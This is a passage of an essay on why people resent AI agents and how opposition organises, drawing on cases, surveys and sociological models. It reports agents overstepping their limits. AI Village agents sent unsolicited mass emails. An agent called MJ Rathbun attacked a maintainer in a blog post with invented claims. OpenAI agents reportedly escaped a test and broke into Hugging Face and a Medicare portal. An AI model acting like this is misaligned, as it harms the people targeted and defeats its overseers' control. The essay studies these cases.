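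Most of Pike's message was about the AI industry, which he accused of damaging the planet and society and wasting trillions. He was plainly already angry about AI, and the agent's email gave him an occasion to say so. This helps explain why his anger looks far out of proportion to the harm done by a note that would have taken him perhaps half a minute to read. Someone with milder views might have deleted it.

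Most recipients apparently did something like that. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained, and the one confirmed warm reply came from Laurie Blake, who has a chair-caning business in Canada. Three known complaints out of hundreds of emails is about one per cent. The famous reaction was not typical, though some of the silent recipients were surely annoyed too.

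Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, quickly barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and soon barred them from contributing to other people's code projects as well. The agents then built a web form for people to request their help, but Binksmith had not approved it by the end of the week. He conceded that the email ban should have come sooner. Earlier in the autumn, agents in the project had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, which limited the nuisance.

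Willison considered the errors irrelevant because he thought a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic, which makes Claude but had nothing to do with the experiment. They did so because the signature named Claude, which millions of people know, alongside a project few had heard of.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh declined it because matplotlib requires each contribution to have a human who understands it, and because he had written up the problem as practice for newcomers.

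The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his turf. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also presented invented details as fact.

MJ Rathbun's website described Rathbun as an AI agent, and Shambaugh cited this when he turned the code down. He could not find out who had set the agent up. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines, so no company could switch it off.

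The operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack anyone. Their usual instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the post drew criticism, they told the agent to be more professional and left it running for six days. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent.

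The harm went well beyond half a minute of wasted time. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read only its version. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that included quotations from him made up by an AI, and had to withdraw it.

Pike suffered much less than Shambaugh but was much angrier. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and told the unknown operator "I'm not upset", though he thought terror was the right response to what such agents might do next. The comparison suggests that harm is a poor guide to anger. It also suggests that role does not explain the difference, since both men were recipients. Temperament and their existing views of AI may account for most of it.

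Onlookers did take the harm into account. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short post that borrows Shambaugh's title, Willison (2026) judged the attack significantly worse than the AI Village emails because it tried to coerce someone.

Very little changed as a result. The agent published an apology a day later, promising to focus on "the work and not the people", as Mossdorf reports in *WTF*, and kept submitting code to other projects. Its account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Google and Sage could change their agents' behaviour in a day or two because people knew whom to complain to. When nobody takes responsibility for an agent, people can only direct their anger at the software it runs on, the company behind the model, or agents in general.

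### Customer service

Customer service is the most common way people meet an agent they did not choose, since almost everyone has phoned a bank. The caller's role falls between user and recipient, because they chose the bank and started the conversation but wanted to talk to a person instead of an agent.

Customers say they dislike this. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by Gartner, a research firm, 64 per cent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The most common worry, at 60 per cent, was that it would become harder to reach a person, while 42 per cent worried about wrong answers. People seem to mind losing access to a person more than they mind mistakes, which fits the claim about role. Also, 53 per cent said they would consider going to a competitor, though fewer may actually do so.

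Experiments support this. Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada found that people chose a chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. This was partly because they disliked any service that starts with a gatekeeper who may fail and pass them on to someone else.

The evidence on satisfaction afterwards is less clear. In a 2025 survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries by Qualtrics, which sells survey software, nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. In most other uses, people choose the AI and can give up when it doesn't help, which could explain some of the gap. The quality of the customer service bots could equally explain it.

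AI that helps a human worker behind the scenes seems to cause little trouble. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support workers who received AI-suggested replies. With the suggestions, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. The customers were still talking to a person and had little way of knowing about the suggestions.

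Some firms that replaced staff with AI have since brought people back. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and satisfying customers as well as human agents did. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always reach a human. That summer, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision and apologised.

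Neither reversal was a customer backlash. Klarna kept its assistant and continued to give it more work. Commonwealth Bank backed down after its employees' union objected that the number of calls was rising, not falling. Customers who dislike a bot mostly complain or leave, and leaving keeps some of the anger from building up. Anger should build up more where people can't leave, as with a benefits office or the only water company in town, so a right to reach a person would matter most there.

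### What happens when the machine admits it

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu, soon tested Huffman's prediction that people would hang up on an obvious robot. In this field experiment, a financial services company in Asia phoned more than 6,200 customers with a scripted sales offer. Customers were randomly assigned to a human caller, a chatbot that disclosed what it was, or a chatbot that did not.

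Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as well as experienced staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. The script, offer and voice were the same, so the quality of the call can't explain the fall. After disclosure, customers hung up sooner and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller if disclosure came late in the call or the customer had used AI before.

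The experiment predates the chatbots that half of Americans now use. It also measured sales, and a customer who declines a loan from a robot is not necessarily angry. Its main lesson is that the companies making the calls had a strong financial reason to hide that the caller was a machine.

Later experiments in other settings find a penalty that depends on the circumstances. Nika Mozafari, Welf Weiger and Maik Hammerschmidt found that disclosing a chatbot lowered customers' trust, and so their willingness to stay, when the service mattered a lot to them. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers who knew it was a chatbot were more willing to stay than those who did not. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, replies written by AI made people feel more "heard" than replies written by humans, unless the replies were labeled as AI-written. That may be why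 the notice on Pike's email did nothing to soften it, since a thank-you note loses most of its purpose when the reader knows an AI wrote it.

Concealing an agent can also hurt a company later. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported thirteen experiments in 2025 in which people who admitted using AI for their work were trusted less, and people exposed by someone else were trusted less still. A company that hides its agent therefore gains on each call but risks a larger loss if the truth comes out. Many will take that risk, since a single call seldom reveals the agent.

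### The norms of the setting

Harmless contact can break a rule people care about. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, holds that every setting has norms about who may pass which information to whom, and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem has no complaint if the doctor tells a nurse, but has a serious one if the doctor tells the patient's employer, even if the employer does nothing about it.

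The theory accounts for the earlier cases quite well. Programmers leave email addresses in their code so that others can discuss the code with them, and AI Village's agents used them to send fan mail. MJ Rathbun took up an exercise meant to teach beginners. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) makes a related complaint about promotional emails in which an AI tailors the praise to each recipient. He considers them worse than an ordinary mass mailing because they are "fundamentally dishonest". Unlike a mass mailing, they imply that someone has read the recipient's book.

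Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024), in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, applied the theory to seven uses of AI that made the news. They collected 184,637 Facebook and Reddit posts, scored the sentiment of each from −1 to +1, and read 70 news articles and 11 company statements.

| Case | What happened | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Siri, 2019 | Apple's contractors listened to users' recordings | 0.13 |
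| Ofqual, 2020 | An algorithm helped set British pupils' exam grades | 0.12 |
| Watson, 2011 | IBM's system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 0.12 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Google DeepMind's system beat a Go champion | 0.10 |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Police searched faces against photos taken from the web | 0.07 |
| Tesla, 2016 | A driver died with Autopilot on | 0.06 |
| Bourdain, 2021 | A documentary used an AI copy of a dead chef's voice | 0.01 |

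The Bourdain case is the best evidence here for the claim about role. The film contained about 50 seconds of artificial speech, in which a copy of Anthony Bourdain's voice read words he had written. Nobody was hurt, yet the discussion was more negative than the discussion of a fatal crash. The objections in news articles were that he could not consent and that the audience had not been told. Oomen and colleagues concluded that, across all the cases, people objected less to the technology than to missing consent, poor transparency and having no say.

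The statistical evidence for that conclusion is weak. Posts about uses of AI where people had been asked for consent scored only 0.03 higher than posts about uses where they had not, on a scale that spans two points. With so many posts, almost any difference will be statistically significant. There are also only seven cases, and those without consent differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much was at stake. For example, pupils lost university places because of Ofqual's algorithm.

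Two of the scores are also misleading. Ofqual's looks positive because people were celebrating the algorithm's withdrawal. Siri accounted for half of all the posts and had the highest score, although the news articles about it were hostile. Its score may be high because a search for "Siri" also collects a lot of ordinary chat about phones. The news articles are better evidence than the scores, though they reflect journalists' choices about what to criticize.

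Norms can also explain too much, because after any outcry someone can find a norm that the technology broke. The theory is more useful if it predicts backlash in advance. It suggests that people will accept agents for contact they already expect from machines, such as appointment reminders, and take offence when the contact matters because a person made the effort.

An episode at Vanderbilt University in 2023 fits the rule. An office there emailed students to console them after a mass shooting at another university, and a line at the bottom disclosed that ChatGPT had helped with the wording. The students were outraged, even though they belonged to the university, knew who had sent the email and could read the disclosure. The office apologised. No agent was involved, since people had decided to send the message, but students would hardly have reacted better if an agent had sent it.

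### Agents for other people

People are fairly relaxed about agents that others choose to use. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April. Each participant read 12 short scenarios about agents that respond to people's feelings or needs, such as suggesting a break when the agent notices you are overwhelmed with work, or giving directions to a visitor who looks lost in a hospital. The agent was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot controlled remotely by a person.

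Participants rated whether they would seek the service out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. In all 12 scenarios, their gladness for others was higher than their own interest in using it. The average gap was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one step on the original five-point scale. Before ChatGPT, Horowitz and colleagues found much the same for driverless cars and autonomous surgery.

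People who would never use an agent were still content for their neighbours to use one, which suggests that the public does not object to agents as such. But the question included the words "who wanted to use it", so it assumed consent, and participants did not rate how they would feel if a neighbour's agent phoned them. The participants were also frequent chatbot users (half used one daily), and Mathur and colleagues told them to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human.

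A person could sincerely welcome other people's agents and still be furious the first time one calls during dinner. Polls that cover only the use of agents will miss this.

### One email, changed one feature at a time

The real cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature mattered, but an invented case can hold the other features constant. Suppose that Nadia, a retired teacher, runs a free website of chemistry experiments. An agent sends her a warm, unsolicited note signed "Emma" that praises the site and asks for nothing. The note doesn't mention AI or name the agent's owner, and it is no use to her. She spends twenty seconds on it and is rather pleased. A week later she learns that hundreds of teachers have had the same note and that Emma doesn't exist. She feels foolish and cross, although she lost only twenty seconds.

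Disclosing that an AI agent wrote a message removes the deception, but the message is still an intrusion. If the note to Nadia had opened with that disclosure, she would never have felt foolish. But she would have known at once that no one had admired her website, and might have been irritated a week sooner. Pike received something close to this.

Naming an owner would have helped her in a different way. The note would have been just as empty, but she could have complained to someone and had it stopped. Pike's email also named its owner, so naming one clearly does not prevent anger, but it directs the anger at the right target and makes it pass sooner.

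Usefulness would probably change her reaction most. Suppose that instead of praising the site, the note points out that one experiment tells pupils to pour water into concentrated acid, which can make the mixture boil and spit. Nadia corrects the page that evening. She may still find it odd that Emma isn't real, but she is glad of the message. The agent has intruded on her as much as before, so her reaction must depend on what she got out of the contact as well as on her role.

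If Nadia had signed up for a service that reviews teaching websites, she would be a user rather than a recipient, and she would see the empty note as a poor product and cancel. She would still object to the false name, because her consent to hear from an agent would not include consent to be deceived.

The number of messages can change any of these answers. One useful email helps the recipient, but forty a week are a lot of work to deal with, even if every one is honest and signed. A post by DB Pro on agent email sensibly proposes that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally.

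These reactions are guesses, and researchers would struggle to check them. They could send volunteers emails covering all sixteen combinations of the four features, but volunteers have agreed to receive the emails, so the experiment would not test contact without consent. Laboratory studies will therefore tend to understate how strongly people react to unsolicited contact. Companies can run the experiment on people who have not volunteered, as Luo's team did with a lender, but they are mainly interested in sales and have little reason to measure anger.

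### Unsolicited contact that people welcome

Some recipients don't mind unsolicited emails from agents. DB Pro's post describes two such emails as "relevant, brief, and open about how they were produced". The security expert Bruce Schneier got one from an agent whose operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and told it not to claim to be human. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier was more amused than annoyed, and remarked that plenty of humans send him similar messages. He and Pike are both eminent, and both got an unsolicited email from an agent that said it was an AI, so consent and disclosure can't explain why Schneier was amused and Pike was furious.

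The largest piece of counterevidence comes from job interviews. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants rated the AI interviews about as highly as the human ones, and those interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI.

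Most of the applicants the experiment assigned to the AI were content, though they had not chosen it. But unlike Pike, they wanted something from the call and had good reason to be patient. Even so, about 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, giving up a chance at a job. If one person in twenty will do that, a smaller but still sizeable number may well go to a meeting or sign a complaint about calls that offer them nothing.

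The same recipient can quickly go from one reaction to the other, as happened at curl, an open-source project that makes a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained for years that people were sending AI-generated security reports about bugs that did not exist. Then in September 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a long list of suspected bugs that AI tools had helped him find. Stenberg's team had not asked for this list either, but it was accurate and Rogers stood behind it. They made dozens of fixes and thanked him publicly.

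The bad reports kept coming because they took almost no effort to send and a volunteer had to spend time disproving each one. At the end of January 2026, Stenberg stopped paying rewards for security reports, even those that identified real bugs.

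## How scattered dislike becomes sudden organised opposition

Most people who dislike AI agents do little more than delete an agent's email or hang up on its call. But people decide whether to act partly by watching whether others do, so opposition can grow from scattered complaints to protests and votes within weeks, even if average opinion hardly changes.

### One hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter, and the threshold is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the risks. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted. Another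 has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

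An unbroken chain of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve. He kept the average at 25 and changed only how widely the thresholds spread around it. In each round of the calculation, people join if their threshold is no higher than the share already acting, and the rounds continue until that share stops changing. In symbols, r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share acting in round t and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or lower.

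The number of rioters creeps up to about six as the spread widens. When the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. The formula gives these results for a crowd just below that point and another just above it:

| People acting after round | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 12 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
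| Standard deviation 13 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 23 | 45 | 94 | 100 |

The second crowd takes seven rounds to reach 12 people and only four more to reach 94. Anyone watching at round seven would see a small fringe and might reasonably expect it to stay small.

Pollsters measure how much people dislike AI, but they do not ask how many neighbours would have to turn up at a council meeting before the respondent went too. Two cities with identical poll results could therefore react very differently. The same city could also react differently on two occasions, because chance affects who is present. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where people's thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before they join in, are spread evenly from 0 to 99. In 37 per cent of those crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14 per cent one person acts alone, so about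 half never grow beyond one person.

The chance of a large protest also depends on the number of incidents that could set one off. If each incident independently has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a large riot, a town with ten incidents has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one such riot. Every new group of agents brings more incidents, so a large protest can become more likely even if people's attitudes stay the same.

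The model is less useful for specific forecasts. Its simplest version assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing and that nobody who joins ever leaves. Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, and after any outburst it is easy to think of thresholds that would have produced it. Granovetter also took people's thresholds as given, while other researchers have tried to explain what makes people more ready to act.

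### Accidents that people read as warnings

A signal event is an incident that people take as a sign of worse to come, so it affects opinion more than its direct harm alone would. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares a train crash that kills many people with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory. The crash may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand how trains go wrong. The small accident can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology.

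Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules, and increased opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also began shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

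People can become alarmed without an accident. They may conclude that managers are hiding something when a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, or that experts don't understand the hazard when scientists argue over a study. Reassurance can also backfire. If officials say that a contaminant in the water is a very small risk compared with others, people may decide that the officials don't care about those it will harm. A robotaxi company that responds to a death by citing its crash statistics may give the same impression.

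### How alarm grows as it spreads

Most people hear about an accident from someone else. The company issues a statement, a journalist picks out the most striking part, a campaign group explains what it means, and a friend passes on a version of that. Kasperson and colleagues call each of these an amplification station, because each drops some details and stresses others. The person at the end does this too, noticing only part of the news and deciding what it implies. They then discuss it with people they trust, and either put up with the risk or act against it.

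Their actions become news in turn, so people who ignored the original accident hear that sales have fallen, crowds have gathered or a legislature has passed a rule. Kasperson and colleagues compare the process to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In one of their cases, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. A careful developer of AI agents could lose customers in the same way after a careless competitor's accident.

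Kasperson and colleagues expected coverage to amplify public concern about a risk when it is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the story comes with powerful symbols, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy. Heavy coverage may be enough even if it is balanced. The same process can also reduce concern. Radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt are serious dangers that caused little public concern at the time.

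Amplification has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which a message about a controversial topic passed from person to person, and the sense of risk grew along the way.

But a framework that allows for both amplification and attenuation can fit any outcome. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have a full theory and left open whether anyone could ever predict a particular controversy. HSE (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concluded that the framework raised useful research questions but did not fully explain the influence of the media. It found that people weighed what they read against their own experience.

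### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

An accident might do lasting damage partly because trust is hard to rebuild. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people usually come to trust an institution slowly but can stop trusting it after a single mistake. He and his colleagues gave people 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant, such as managers falsifying records or training employees carefully, and asked how each would change their trust in the managers.

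*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually describes a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is vague. When a plant runs safely for a day, newspapers have no event to report.

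Critics suspected that the result had more to do with nuclear power, which many people already disliked, so bad news confirmed what they believed. Eiser and White tested this by telling people about six good and six bad events in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, as before, but good news had the larger effect for drug companies.

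Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They found that people with clear opinions for or against it interpreted events to fit those opinions, while undecided people were more affected by bad news than by good. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found that existing trust tends to persist. People who initially distrusted the nuclear or food industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether good or bad.

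Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people by post about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. If the worst nuclear accident in history changed these people's views only a little, a lesser incident is unlikely to greatly change the opinions of people who have already made up their minds.

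Slovic's asymmetry should therefore matter most for technologies on which people are undecided, and few people have settled views about AI agents. Companies may build trust faster than he feared. Eiser and White found that news of a good general policy raised trust in nuclear managers more than news of a single good event (3.64 points against 2.50). By that logic, a bank would gain more trust from a rule that callers can always reach a person than from publicising one call its agent handled well.

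### How beliefs cascade

A shocking event can also spread a belief far beyond the people who have any evidence for it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, others can think of examples more easily, so the danger seems more plausible to them and they talk about it too.

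This keeps going for two reasons. People who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and once they accept a belief, the next person treats their acceptance as further evidence. Others go along with what seems to be the accepted view, whatever they privately think, because they want approval or fear criticism.

Suppose a hospital's AI booking agent cancels a patient's scan by mistake and her daughter posts about it. Neighbours who don't know how often the agent makes mistakes share the post because the daughter seems certain. Others remember their own cancelled appointments and blame the agent, though a receptionist may have been at fault. By the end of the week, a nurse who knows that the agent makes fewer errors than the old system says nothing, because defending it would make her seem not to care about patients. The neighbours hear no disagreement,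 so they become more certain.

Kuran and Sunstein stress that relying on others is often sensible for people who know little, and that people with good information of their own may not be swayed. This reliance can still lead to a widespread mistake. Kuran and Sunstein were worried about mass scares over minor risks, and wanted to give officials more protection from sudden public demands.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who try to start cascades that will help their cause. Environmental groups publicise disasters to win tighter regulation, and companies publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Spreading by cascade is therefore not evidence that a belief is false, and the booking agent in the invented town might really be dangerous.

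Polls can miss an opinion if people fear disapproval and hide it until enough others voice it. Kuran had earlier used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Hidden opposition seems less likely to cause a surprise with AI, because Americans already criticise it freely. If people are hiding their views on AI, they may be the ones who like it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

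A series of disclosures that began in July 2026 seemed to have all the features of a signal event. OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew at first (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The direct harm was limited, but the technology was unfamiliar and the people in charge of it had lost control without noticing.

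If such events move opinion sharply, polls from September onwards should show it. Three questions allow a rough comparison. Reuters/Ipsos polls have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University repeated its March question about harm in daily life. In October, AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, as Pew Research Center had in February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports the October result.

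| Percentage of US adults | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36 (August) | 39 (September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55 (March) | 53 (September) |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew Research Center, then Bull) | 63 (February) | 64 (October) |

Opinion barely moved. The Reuters figure was the highest since the question was first asked, but the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about as precise, a gap between them of less than about four points could easily be chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosures, so it is a poor baseline. Quinnipiac described its result as "little changed". The third comparison is between two pollsters, and the difference in their methods could hide a small shift but probably not a large one.

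The larger rises in dislike came before anyone had heard of the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused them. Quinnipiac had recorded a jump by March, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* had reported one from Gallup by the end of July. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Americans feared someone at home could lose work to AI.

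Months of news about agents hacking into computer systems may have changed what people fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The following month, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) described a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The news probably contributed to the fear of hacking, but without an earlier round of the same question, we can't tell how much the figure rose. People could also have been thinking of criminals who use AI to hack. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing it.

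Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because so much else was happening. An Anthropic researcher had quit over the danger to humanity, according to Reuters, and 69 per cent of respondents to its poll had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development. An election campaign was under way, and President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have reassured some of his supporters. In the October poll, 51 per cent of Republicans said AI was good for society, while 63 per cent of Democrats said it was bad. To isolate an incident's effect, a pollster would have to question the same people just before and just after it, as Eiser did with Chernobyl, which requires lucky timing.

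The Chernobyl survey suggests why there was no jump. Many people already distrusted the companies, so the incidents mostly confirmed what they believed. By the end of September, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot.

Officials reacted much more strongly, with lawsuits and inquiries. Ordinary people had little to join, because the break-ins happened on computers hardly anyone could picture, the victims were a company and a government agency, and no local body had a decision to make. In March, protesters in San Francisco had marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the office of another developer, xAI, to demand a pause in AI development. Someone in Ohio who was just as angry after reading about the break-ins in August had no AI developer's office nearby to march to.

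### The campaign against data centres

Opposition to data centres became organised in the same months. New York State paused construction of new ones in July 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

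Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. These were the campaigns' reasons, and ballots don't record why people voted. But households near a data centre can expect to face all of these problems, and can object to them without having an opinion about AI. In ABC News' October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, while 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, so at least nine in every hundred adults opposed the data centres without thinking AI was bad for society.

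A visible local cost gives people a reason to act that most news about AI does not. Opposition in the ABC poll was even higher when the question was about respondents' own communities. People who worry about AI in general can leave the problem to others, since one more letter to a senator will hardly matter, but people whose electricity bills may go up have a personal stake and neighbours who share it.

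Opponents also had a decision that they could block. Where it went to a ballot, thresholds mattered less. Hardly anyone needs to wait for a crowd before voting, because voting is secret and safe and takes the same effort however many others do it. Granovetter did suggest that some people's votes depend on how others are voting, but this effect should be weaker than in a riot.

Once a measure is on the ballot, average opinion becomes a fairly good guide to the outcome. Two-thirds of the country opposed new data centres, and more opposed having one nearby, so a forecaster should have expected opponents to win nearly every local vote. But average opinion could not predict which towns would hold a vote. In most places someone has to draft the measure, collect signatures and persuade others to help, which depends on a few people with low thresholds for acting. Places where opponents had already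 organised were more likely to vote on a measure, so the 41 results probably overstate how strongly a typical town would have voted against data centres.

Those few people find it much easier to start when a group already exists. Many towns have a residents' association, an environmental group or a set of neighbours who once opposed a warehouse, and the members already know each other and when the council meets. Granovetter showed why acquaintance matters with the example of a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has. In a crowd of 100, 48 people are rioting, which is not quite enough. But he knows 20 people there, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives friends twice as much weight as strangers. He therefore counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

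Friendship doesn't always help a protest grow. In Granovetter's simulations of a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually broke the chain of people joining and left a single rioter. Friendships are more useful for bringing in people who were nearly ready to act, and a town near a data centre probably has many of them.

The cascades Kuran and Sunstein describe can also be local, which helps explain how a town can turn strongly against a project while national polls stay flat. Residents hear the same stories from the same neighbours, and news that another town has voted down a project makes stopping their own seem more achievable. For early warning, a forecaster would learn more from council agendas and petition counts than from another national survey.

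Few AI agents meet these conditions. Robotaxis do, but software agents sold to private companies mostly do not. A software agent that answers the phone at a city's benefits office comes closer, because the council can cancel the contract, callers can't go elsewhere, and the staff it would replace often have a union. If organised opposition to software agents begins, it is more likely to start at a public office like that than at a company that makes far more calls.

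## Past technologies that met a backlash, and one that did not

Some earlier technologies have gone from first complaints to lasting rules. People acted on their opposition to threshing machines, nuclear power, genetically modified food and Google's camera glasses. Nanotechnology did not meet such opposition, although many researchers expected it to. People encountered all five as users, bystanders or recipients, much as they now encounter AI agents.

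### Threshing machines, 1830 to 1832

English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter in barns, beating grain out of its husks with a flail. This work earned them up to half of their winter income. In 1786 Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine that made each worker about five times as productive when powered by horses, and ten times when powered by water. Women and boys could tend it, so farmers hired fewer men. The farmer was the machine's user, and the labourer was a recipient who lost wages and had no say in the purchase.

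Labourers in Wimbledon, then a country parish, threatened a farmer over his new machine as early as 1791, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Crowds broke machines in East Anglia in 1816 and 1822. The largest wave began on 24 August 1830, when about two dozen men destroyed a machine at Wingmore, a hamlet in Kent. They had first warned local farmers to stop using theirs, and some had. The magistrates took almost a month to meet. The court could have transported the first machine-breakers it tried to a penal colony for seven years, but it gave them four days in gaol.

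Labourers elsewhere read the sentence as approval. Machine-breaking and wage protests spread, along with threatening letters signed "Swing", the name of a fictitious leader. The riots took twelve weeks to reach central southern England, but then moved so fast that the crowds in Wiltshire rose and dispersed within about a week. According to Randall's *Captain Swing* (2009), local historians have since counted 3,283 incidents across the country, more than twice as many as the standard history listed.

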